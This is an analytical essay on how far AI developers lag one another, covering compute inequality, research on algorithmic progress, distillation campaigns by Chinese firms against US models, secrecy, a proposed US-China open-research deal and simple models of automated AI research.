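| Developer | Country | Best model | Score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | None |
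| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3 months |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 6 months |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 6 months |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6 months |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | 7 months |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7 months |

Anthropic and OpenAI were effectively tied, because each score has a margin of error of about three points. Google, xAI and Meta were about as far behind them as the leading Chinese developers were. The "US frontier" in these comparisons therefore came from two companies. The scores may understate Google's position, since its best entry came from Flash, its line of smaller models.

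The lead can change quickly. Google took it in November 2025 and lost it 23 days later. Of the 13 models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. No developer has left all the others behind, which fits Hanson and Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. But only two or three developers have reached the frontier since 2024, so progress has spread less widely than "distributed" might suggest.

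Most of the estimates also compare the leader only with its best follower, so they provide little information about the others. The French developer Mistral released Mistral Medium 3.5 in April 2026 with a score of 142.5, a level the frontier had passed 16 months earlier. Because so few developers are near the top, one company can greatly change the measured gap. The gap between open-weight and closed models halved from April to July 2026, mostly because of Moonshot, and would have stayed much wider if Moonshot had kept Kimi K3's weights private.

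All these figures cover only models that outsiders could test. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Followers also have unreleased models, so the lag between public models could be longer or shorter than the lag between developers' best internal models.

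## Whether unequal compute produces unequal ability

The Chinese developers that were a few months behind in 2026 had far less compute than the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet in June 2026, Zhipu (Z.ai)'s GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind the US frontier. Compute explains most of the growth in frontier ability over several years, but at any one time a tenfold advantage in compute seems to give a developer a lead of only some months.

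### How unequal compute is

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading US developers were using at the end of 2025, whether they owned the chips or rented them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working AI compute at 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents at that time, depending on how long buyers take to install new chips. Dividing one by the other gives rough shares:

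| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4–5% |

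Together the five probably used less than half of the total. Google as a whole owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but rented much of this to cloud customers or used it for other products.

Among these five, compute is a poor guide to ability. Google DeepMind may have had as much compute as OpenAI, but by September 2026 its best model was about six months behind the frontier. Meta may have had nearly as much as Anthropic, but its best model scored the same as DeepSeek's at that time. Anthropic had the best model with about two thirds of OpenAI's compute. The dates of these figures don't match exactly. Total compute is also only a rough measure of what a developer can use for research, since OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers.

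The difference between countries is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The comparison with Colossus 2 covers only one site in each country, and Chinese developers also rent compute through the cloud and use smuggled chips. But they can't easily make up the difference with domestic hardware. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much total compute as Nvidia.

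The leaders are also buying more compute quickly. OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of its rival xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. A developer with a weaker model but spare chips may therefore strengthen the leader. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, so they have less money to spend on compute.

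### The "secret sauce" study

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from its developer's own methods. It uses data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It measures performance mainly by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, corrected for guessing. It estimates each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it was trained on.

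They then fitted the equation ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε, where y is the model's score and c is its training compute. The left-hand side is the score in log-odds, a scale on which equal steps matter less and less as a score gets close to 0 or 100%. The other terms divide up the score as follows:

| Term | What it captures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| β·log₁₀(c) | Training compute | Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds |
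| δ | Progress shared by all developers, in three periods | Worth 7.5 times more compute between the first and last periods |
| ν | The developer's own methods, data and skill | Worth up to about 61 times the compute of a small developer |
| ε | Everything else about a particular model | A 41-fold difference in efficiency between models near the top and bottom of a developer's range |

For example, if a model scores 50%, ten times the compute would raise its score to about 69%. The researchers convert the other effects into compute by comparing them with the effect of compute on scores. Shared progress added 0.69 to the log-odds, slightly less than a tenfold increase in compute would add, so it was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. The 41-fold figure compares the 90th and 10th percentiles, after allowing for release date and developer.

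Compute was by far the most important factor at the frontier. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two developers 0.3, while GPT-4.5's poor efficiency by OpenAI's standards subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarise as 80 to 90% at the frontier.

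That result compares models released more than a year apart, during a period when the top models' estimated training compute rose almost 5,000-fold, more than anything else could have changed. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in performance, while developer effects explained 14% and differences between individual models 47%. Developer and model differences matter more when comparing rivals at a single moment. Ten times the compute raises performance by 0.79 in log-odds, but the 41-fold difference in efficiency between models of the same developer is equivalent to almost 1.3. A poorer developer's unusually efficient model can therefore outperform a richer developer's ordinary one.

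The study gives less support to the idea that frontier developers have secret methods that make them more efficient. Nvidia and Microsoft were the two most efficient developers, at about 60 times the efficiency of small developers. The central estimate for OpenAI was about ten times, but the margin of error runs from a fifth to more than 500 times. The effects for Anthropic and xAI were also not statistically significant. The data include too few of their models to show whether their own methods gave them an advantage.

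### What the study cannot show

MMLU-Pro has a maximum score and mainly tests knowledge and short reasoning, so the results may not apply to long tasks such as writing software. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with a hard mathematics test and again found that compute mattered most at the frontier, where it explained about three quarters of performance. But shared progress was worth 11 times more compute, and the difference between a developer's own models rose to 186-fold. Some developers had probably concentrated on mathematics.

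The data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, because the researchers had no figures for the compute these models use at inference. When they added the ten excluded models, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor. Reasoning models have since come to dominate the frontier, so the study describes an earlier stage of AI development.

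The compute figures for closed models are outside estimates. If GPT-4.5 used only a tenth of the compute the study assumes, the contribution of compute to the increase of 2.5 would fall from 2.9 to 2.1. The main finding would still hold, but it is somewhat more sensitive to the choice of models. Among the larger half of major developers' models, ten times the compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, compute would account for about 70% of the increase from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. The 809 models are also less independent than they look, since 770 of the entries from the main leaderboard derive from only 211 base models.

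The study's most serious limitation for comparing rivals is probably that it counts only the compute used to train each model. AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments, so a rich developer can use compute to find better methods, and the regression will attribute the gains to the methods rather than the compute. A small model trained on a larger model's outputs also looks very efficient, because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. We can't infer from the study how good OpenAI's methods would have been if it had run a tenth as many experiments.

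### Innovations that help large developers more

The regression assumes that a better method multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) challenge this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements from a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements each saved less than half of the compute, and together the improvements raised training efficiency less than tenfold. Earlier research had estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

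They found most of the missing gain in changes that become more valuable as training runs grow. They trained Transformers of different sizes alongside LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives Transformers a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training text contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the three gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. In a very small training run, the total might be only about 20-fold.

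A poor developer can therefore adopt the same published design as a rich one and get much less from it. If both use Transformers, the richer one still has only ten times the compute, but the extra compute improves its models more than it would have with LSTMs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise distinguishes innovations that add the same amount of ability at every compute budget from those that add more as budgets grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms do not help until a developer has enough compute to use them.

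Small developers may also fail to find such innovations. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a change that greatly improves large training runs may help only modestly in a small test, or even make performance worse. Epoch AI notes that Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, the laws describing how performance improves with scale, and reasoning models. But a shortage of compute can encourage invention. DeepSeek developed more efficient methods for handling long texts and for reinforcement learning, and a developer with smaller training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. Epoch AI still expects the richer developers to innovate at least as fast, partly because they can afford the best researchers.

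The evidence for scale-dependent innovations is fairly weak. In an essay on AI software progress, Epoch AI objects that the experiments were tiny and that the results extrapolate from them by about five orders of magnitude. The LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as Transformers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analyzed historical models and found that changes in how steeply performance rises with scale had contributed very little to progress.

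Better training data may explain much of the progress instead. According to Epoch AI's essay, models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by innovations that only help at large scale. A small developer can use better data too, if it can get it.

### Whether small budgets will catch up

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), who were among the researchers who found that some innovations favour large developers, argue that unequal compute will eventually stop mattering much. They compare a leader that raises its spending 3.6-fold every year with a small developer that always spends $1,000 on training. Both benefit from hardware that becomes 1.4 times as cost-effective each year and from algorithms that become 2.8 times as efficient. The small developer's effective compute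 therefore grows almost fourfold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

They measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Their formula is L = 1,070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7, where C is effective compute and 1.7 is a floor that no model can get below. Ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above this floor. That is a large improvement when loss is far above the floor, but when loss is already close to it, even an enormous compute advantage hardly changes the total. The gap between the two developers therefore grows at first, peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks.

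The lag behaves quite differently. The following figures come from the same formula and growth rates, with the avoidable loss at the start set to 100:

| Years after equal budgets | Leader's spending advantage | Gap in loss | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6-fold | 14 | 6 months |
| 3 | 45-fold | 24 | 17 months |
| 5 | 580-fold | 22 | 29 months |
| 10 | 340,000-fold | 10 | 58 months |

After ten years, the two models' losses are much closer than they were after three, but the small developer is almost five years behind. Whether it has caught up depends on whether the remaining difference in loss matters.

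Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that developers with small budgets always catch up eventually on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers. On a measure with no upper limit, the gap usually persists or keeps growing. They give the example of chess, where a cheap smartphone can now beat any human champion. A bigger computer is no longer useful against people, but it still helps against another strong program.

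The gap between two developers' models can shrink on one measure while growing on another. Suppose a single mistake ruins a task with many steps. A follower whose model makes mistakes in 2% of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps, while a leader with a 1% error rate has the same chance at 69 steps. Later, the follower's error rate falls to 0.2% and the leader's to 0.05%. The gap in error rates has shrunk from 1 percentage point to 0.15, but the leader now has an even chance of finishing a task of almost 1,400 steps, compared with about 350 for the follower.

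So far, the evidence supports the catch-up argument mainly for abilities that are no longer at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period they studied. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between the best models and those priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens narrowed rapidly. But a model that is cheap to use may have been expensive to train. When Gundlach and colleagues used the number of parameters as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

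Results since then have been mixed in the way Fogelson and colleagues would expect. In 2026, DeepSeek's best model was close to OpenAI's on a well-known programming test but far behind on a harder private one. On Epoch AI's index, which has no upper limit, the gap between the best Chinese and US scores was wider in July 2026 than in May 2024, although the Chinese models were behind by less time. These results don't directly test the original argument, because the leading Chinese developers do not have fixed budgets and have kept up partly by greatly increasing their own spending.

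The argument also assumes that all developers get new algorithms at the same time. Fogelson and colleagues accept that secrecy could slow small developers down, but argue that convergence on limited measures will still happen eventually if even a little progress is shared. Convergence may come too late to matter in a takeoff that lasts only a few years, since the gap in loss takes more than three years to reach its peak in the original calculation.

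### Why a tenfold gap has meant months

A leader with ten times the compute is only as far ahead as the time its follower needs to make up a factor of ten. If the follower's compute quadruples every year and its methods do not improve, that takes about 20 months. Better methods shorten this because they have a similar effect to extra compute. In its essay on software progress, Epoch AI guesses that they reduce the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, though it considers anything from twofold to 50-fold plausible. The table assumes that the leader's compute also quadruples every year and that both developers get each improvement at the same time:

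| Yearly gain from better methods and data | Lag from a tenfold compute gap |
|---|---|
| None | 20 months |
| Twofold | 13 months |
| Tenfold | 7 to 8 months |
| 50-fold | 5 months |

The middle estimate is close to the average lag of seven months between Chinese and US models from 2023 to 2025. This may be partly luck, since the rate of software progress is so uncertain and total spending is a poor measure of training compute. However, two individual models provide a similar example. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about a tenth of the compute behind OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. R1 came out only months after o1 and matched it on some tests.

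Chinese developers have also kept the ratio from growing much. Epoch AI thinks the overall compute gap between China and the United States probably changed little up to early 2026, which would explain why the lag in ability stayed fairly stable. It doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and China's difficulty making enough advanced chips. Horinger's capacity may rise by only about 75% between August 2026 and early 2028.

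If a follower's compute only doubled each year while the leader's quadrupled, and shared methods still improved tenfold a year, a lag of seven or eight months would grow by a little over two months a year, reaching about 14 months after three years. A lead in compute can therefore grow for a long time before it puts the leader several years ahead.

The calculation is more sensitive to how quickly followers get the leader's methods. If every improvement reached them six months late, the same tenfold compute gap would produce a lag of about 11 months, even if both developers' compute grew equally fast. Epoch AI doubts that poorer developers can fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage by inventing or copying methods, but it thinks distillation could reduce the disadvantage several-fold.

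## How ideas and abilities pass between rivals that keep secrets

A follower's remaining work depends on what it gets from the leader. If it learns a new method, it must still run its own experiments and train its own model. If it can collect a stronger model's answers, it can use them to train its own model in some of the same skills. If it gets the model's weights, the parameters that training produces, it needs only the hardware to run the finished model.

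### Papers and people

A published method reaches every developer on the same day, including the leader. Epoch AI points out that the big AI companies still follow the academic literature, so papers don't favour poorer developers much. Using a new method also takes time. If a training run takes three months, a follower that understood the method perfectly on the day it came out would still need three months to train a model with it.

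In practice, followers also have to run experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, and Epoch AI concludes that they still have to pay for research despite copying. They might have had to spend even more without copying, though. Epoch AI also cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. Market value is not the same as technical ability, but a benefit of that size is unlikely to make up for having a tenth of the compute.

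Researchers who change employers can tell their new colleagues within days what papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed. Some have moved from OpenAI to the much poorer Mistral, but many also move to richer employers, especially from universities to companies. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as one at DeepSeek after adjusting for lower prices in China. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there.

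That flow may be weakening. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), a summary of Stanford's AI Index 2026, reports that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the past year. Chinese developers may therefore keep more of their best people, but fewer of those people will have worked inside the leading US companies and learned methods to bring home.

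### Knowing that something works

Rivals can learn a lot just from the news that something is possible. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that many people thought out of reach until somebody broke it. Once one developer succeeds, the others know that the effort is worthwhile and put more people and compute into it.

For months after DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2 in late 2020, outsiders knew its general design but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. A small academic team published its own version, RoseTTAFold, in July 2021, the same day DeepMind published the details. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes matched the real ones, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2.

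Yudkowsky used AlphaFold 2 as an example of a breakthrough that only one developer knew how to put together. He may have been right at the time, but outsiders came close to matching it within seven months. Rivals that quick would stay fairly close to the leader in a takeoff lasting several years, but a one-month takeoff would end before they finished their copy.

Reasoning models spread at least as fast. Several developers released one within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented the idea about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Even if that is true, Anthropic was more than two weeks behind, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. A developer that used a new method only internally would not alert its rivals in this way.

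### Open-weight models

When a developer releases a model's weights, rivals gain access to its abilities at once. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, adapt it and train other models on its outputs. The developer usually keeps the training data and code secret, so others can build on the model but may not know how to make the next one.

The best models are closed, so open weights mainly help weaker developers reach the level of the stronger followers. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), observed that many Chinese companies had needed only six months to get close to the best open models. Some of them had started work on large models only after DeepSeek's success.

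Open weights also help developers in the West. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* notes that a Western developer can legally learn from a Chinese open-weight model such as Kimi, but may not use the outputs of GPT or Claude in the same way. Leading developers can therefore learn from open-weight rivals without sharing anything in return.

This channel depends on what a few companies decide, and they often change their minds. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1, and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Alibaba publishes the weights of most of its models but keeps its best ones closed.

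### What distillation can transfer

Distillation lets a follower learn from a closed model. The term originally meant training a smaller "student" model on all the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to possible next words. A company using a rival's service normally sees only the finished text, so it collects many answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

DeepSeek showed how well this can work when it released R1 in January 2025. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The table compares them with R1 on a hard mathematics contest (AIME), a set of somewhat easier mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Active parameters are those a model uses for each token:

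| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored within five points of R1 on MATH but almost a third lower than R1 on the two harder tests. The smallest model did far worse on AIME. The student models had already learned a great deal from Alibaba's training, so R1 accounts for only part of their scores. A developer without a good base model could not expect the same results.

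Epoch AI found that distillation saved these models several times the pre-training compute on GPQA, and at least a hundred times on MATH. Such large savings on one test are weak evidence of broader ability, so Epoch AI looked at other models, including Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training, so it may account for only some of that saving. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from and do only slightly worse on many tests, but they recall fewer facts.

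Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad ability severalfold, but not tenfold. If the reduction were fourfold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as though it had four tenths. The developer would still need to build its own systems for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, because copying answers is rarely enough to produce good reasoning across many kinds of task.

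### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

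The numbers have since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven Chinese developers. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and over 12 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, so it was getting research help as well as answers to copy.

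None of the three developers that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June, the state-run *Global Times* published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), which quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a common industry technique and said the accusations were meant to hold back China's progress. Anthropic later named SenseTime among the developers distilling its models.

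Even if the counts are all correct, they measure how hard these developers tried to copy Claude, not how much they gained. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. That is enough to matter, but opinions differ widely on how much it matters.

Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers and supports export controls against them, says that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. In a September 2026 advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI go further and call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy. Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5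 in September 2025.

Researchers who follow Chinese models closely tend to give distillation a smaller role. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, considers it a very good way to get a model started on reasoning but far from the main source of Chinese progress. According to Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, a developer might begin with about a million questions and good answers to introduce its model to reasoning in a new field. The developer then has to generate and filter more data, and improve the model with a lot of reinforcement learning. As developers do more reinforcement learning, the copied answers account for less of the final performance.

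The strongest model is not always the best teacher. Lambert reports that open research teams have struggled to improve their training by switching to stronger teachers, and that a smaller model often works better. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have affected Kimi K3, but the US agencies claim that Moonshot extracted significant Fable 5 data to train K3. According to an earlier article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make almost no difference to its next model, while Moonshot's and MiniMax's use was much broader. DeepSeek's campaign in July was about 80 times as large, so that judgement may not apply to its later models.

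Benchmark scores can't settle this disagreement. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which is highly critical of the Chinese developers, accepts that scores alone can't separate the effects of distillation from those of China's own engineering. Distillation probably saves followers a good deal of time and money. But it is unlikely to be the main reason they are close to the leaders, because using it well takes a strong base model and much of the research they would have to do anyway.

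### Theft

A thief can take a method or a finished model. A researcher can memorise a method or write it down in a few pages. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte even at one byte per parameter, so it is harder to copy unnoticed.

A developer that stole a rival's model weights would almost catch up with that rival, provided it had the hardware to run the model. It would then fall further behind again until it improved the model or stole another one. A stolen method takes longer to become useful, because the thief has to train a model with it, but the thief can keep using the method afterwards. A developer short of compute therefore gains more at first from stealing weights, while one with plenty of compute might prefer the method.

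Neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to publicise a successful theft, so outsiders can't tell how often it happens. According to Anthropic, operators of distillation campaigns often use stolen credit cards, passwords and access keys, but these only get them the model's answers.

### How developers and governments are closing the channels

The leading developers now disclose much less about how they make their models. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without training code and only four were fully open source, according to Fudan University's summary of the AI Index. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how many parameters their models have or how much data they trained them on. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a measure of how much developers disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The index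 also covers some information that would be of little use to a rival, such as a model's effects on society.

Secrecy also affects the outside evaluators whom developers invite in. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, evaluators such as the research organisation METR have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish.

Developers are also trying to make distillation harder. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns of use, checks some kinds of account more strictly and shares what it finds with other developers. It is working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training rivals' models without making them worse for ordinary customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. Fudan University reports that US developers have begun to cooperate against distillation, in what Bloomberg called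 a "rare collaboration".

These measures have had mixed results. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Fable 5 because of the model's safeguards, but it switched to an older Claude model and another US developer's best model. One developer's defences are therefore of limited use if a rival sells access to a similar model with weaker defences. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it has not released to the general public.

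By contrast, President Xi Jinping publicly committed China to openness and open source as a strategy in July 2026, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, according to Lambert. For now, developers in other countries can keep building on most of the leading Chinese models.

### Whether secrecy has lengthened lags

There is no clear sign so far that it has. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models were seven months behind on average from 2023 to 2025. Kimi K3 was four to five months behind on the same index in July 2026. The gap in index points shrank and then grew. SCSP, reading approximate values from Epoch AI's chart, puts it at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. It was smallest just after DeepSeek released R1, when reasoning models were new and a follower could gain a lot by adopting one idea.

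However, a steady lag can hide two changes that cancel out. If compute quadruples and methods improve tenfold each year, as in the earlier calculation, a year of progress is worth 40 times as much compute, and a tenfold compute gap produces a lag of seven to eight months. If distillation narrows the compute gap to threefold, the lag drops to less than four months. If new methods then start to reach the follower six months late, the lag goes back up to just over seven months. Secrecy would have added more than three months to the lag, but the total would be about the same as before.

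In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic suggests that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both distillation and the evasion of chip export controls. Under the same assumptions as above, a 12-month lead would require a 40-fold compute gap, or a tenfold gap if methods reached rivals about seven months late. A 24-month lead would require a 1,600-fold gap if methods arrived without delay. Ending distillation would therefore probably not be enough. The allies would also have to make the compute gap much wider, keep their methods secret for much longer, or both. Beren doubts that Chinese progress would slow much without access to the US models.

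### The proposal to open the research instead

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that hoarding could give one developer a decisive lead, and he now wants to make hoarding almost impossible. *AI 2040* (2026), by Kokotajlo and colleagues, recommends a deal in which the United States and China slow down AI development and publish nearly all their AI research, but keep the weights secret. As Kokotajlo explained in an interview with Lawfare in August 2026, new chips would go to data centres with inspectors from both countries and possibly others, and developers would publish what they did there. Separate data centres would run finished models for customers, whose conversations would stay private.

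Each government could see how the other was training its models, so neither would have to trust the other. Publishing the core algorithms and training recipes would also help other companies catch up. Kokotajlo counts this as a benefit because he fears that one company or government could otherwise control all the best AI. He estimates that the US currently leads China by about six months.

In Kokotajlo's earlier model, a leader stays ahead by keeping its own ideas secret. If every developer had to publish, the leader would lose that advantage but keep any advantage in compute. If the deal slowed progress to a quarter of its recent pace, a tenfold compute gap would put followers 30 months behind instead of seven or eight, although the gap in ability would be no wider. Followers would catch up fully only if they also got more compute. *AI 2040* proposes letting outsiders buy computing time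 in the research data centres, which could help.

Publication would also give developers less reason to invest in new methods. Epoch AI refers to the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that firms do less research when rivals can easily copy the results. This would normally be a drawback of openness, but *AI 2040* is meant to slow research.

The leaders have the most to lose from such a deal, so they have the most reason to refuse it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the openness but objects that the plan is only half a deal, because it explains in detail how governments would see how everyone is using their compute, but not how they would make decisions together.

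The deal could also break down after several years of building data centres, and the countries would then race with similar knowledge and far more compute than they have today. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute makes research about three times as fast, so a hundred times as much would make it about ten times as fast. *AI 2040* therefore includes a way for each side to destroy the new data centres if the deal fails. Without that safeguard, the country with the most compute could start to pull ahead as soon as it stopped sharing its research.

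## Whether automated AI research widens a lead

Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute makes research about three times as fast. If so, a leader with that advantage will pull away from any follower that learns nothing from the leader. The gap could grow much faster with automated AI research, in which AI systems do a large share of the work of improving AI. But followers do learn from leaders, and they can automate their own research too. Two small models show what the outcome depends on. They are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured most of their numbers.

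### Rivals that share nothing

Suppose a developer's ability, A (the efficiency of its software, for example), grows according to dA/dt = d·C^m·A^p. C is the developer's compute, and m determines how much extra compute speeds up its research. The exponent p determines how its current ability affects the pace of further progress, and d is a constant that sets the overall speed.

If two developers start with the same ability, never share anything, and have constant amounts of compute, the follower takes c^(−m) times as long as the leader to reach any given level of ability, where c is the follower's compute as a fraction of the leader's. If c is 0.1 and m is 0.5, the follower takes 3.2 times as long, which is close to Kokotajlo's guess.

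This ratio is the same for every value of p, but p determines how far ahead the leader gets. If p is below 1, each doubling of ability takes longer than the one before, because improvements get harder to find and the ability gained so far doesn't make up for it. If p is 1, all doublings take equally long. If p is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and ability in the equation becomes infinite on a particular date. Real growth would hit some limit before then, but until it did, this would be an intelligence explosion.

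In the following table, both developers start with an ability of 1, and the leader's first doubling takes a year:

| p | Each further doubling takes | Leader after three years | Follower after three years | Follower as a share of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 5.0 | 1.9 | 39% |
| 1 | Equally long | 8.0 | 1.9 | 24% |
| 1.5 | 29% less time | 68 | 1.9 | 3% |

In all three cases, the follower has progressed about equally far and needs another six and a half years to reach the leader's current level. But that lag corresponds to a 2.6-fold gap in ability when p is 0.5 and a 35-fold gap when p is 1.5.

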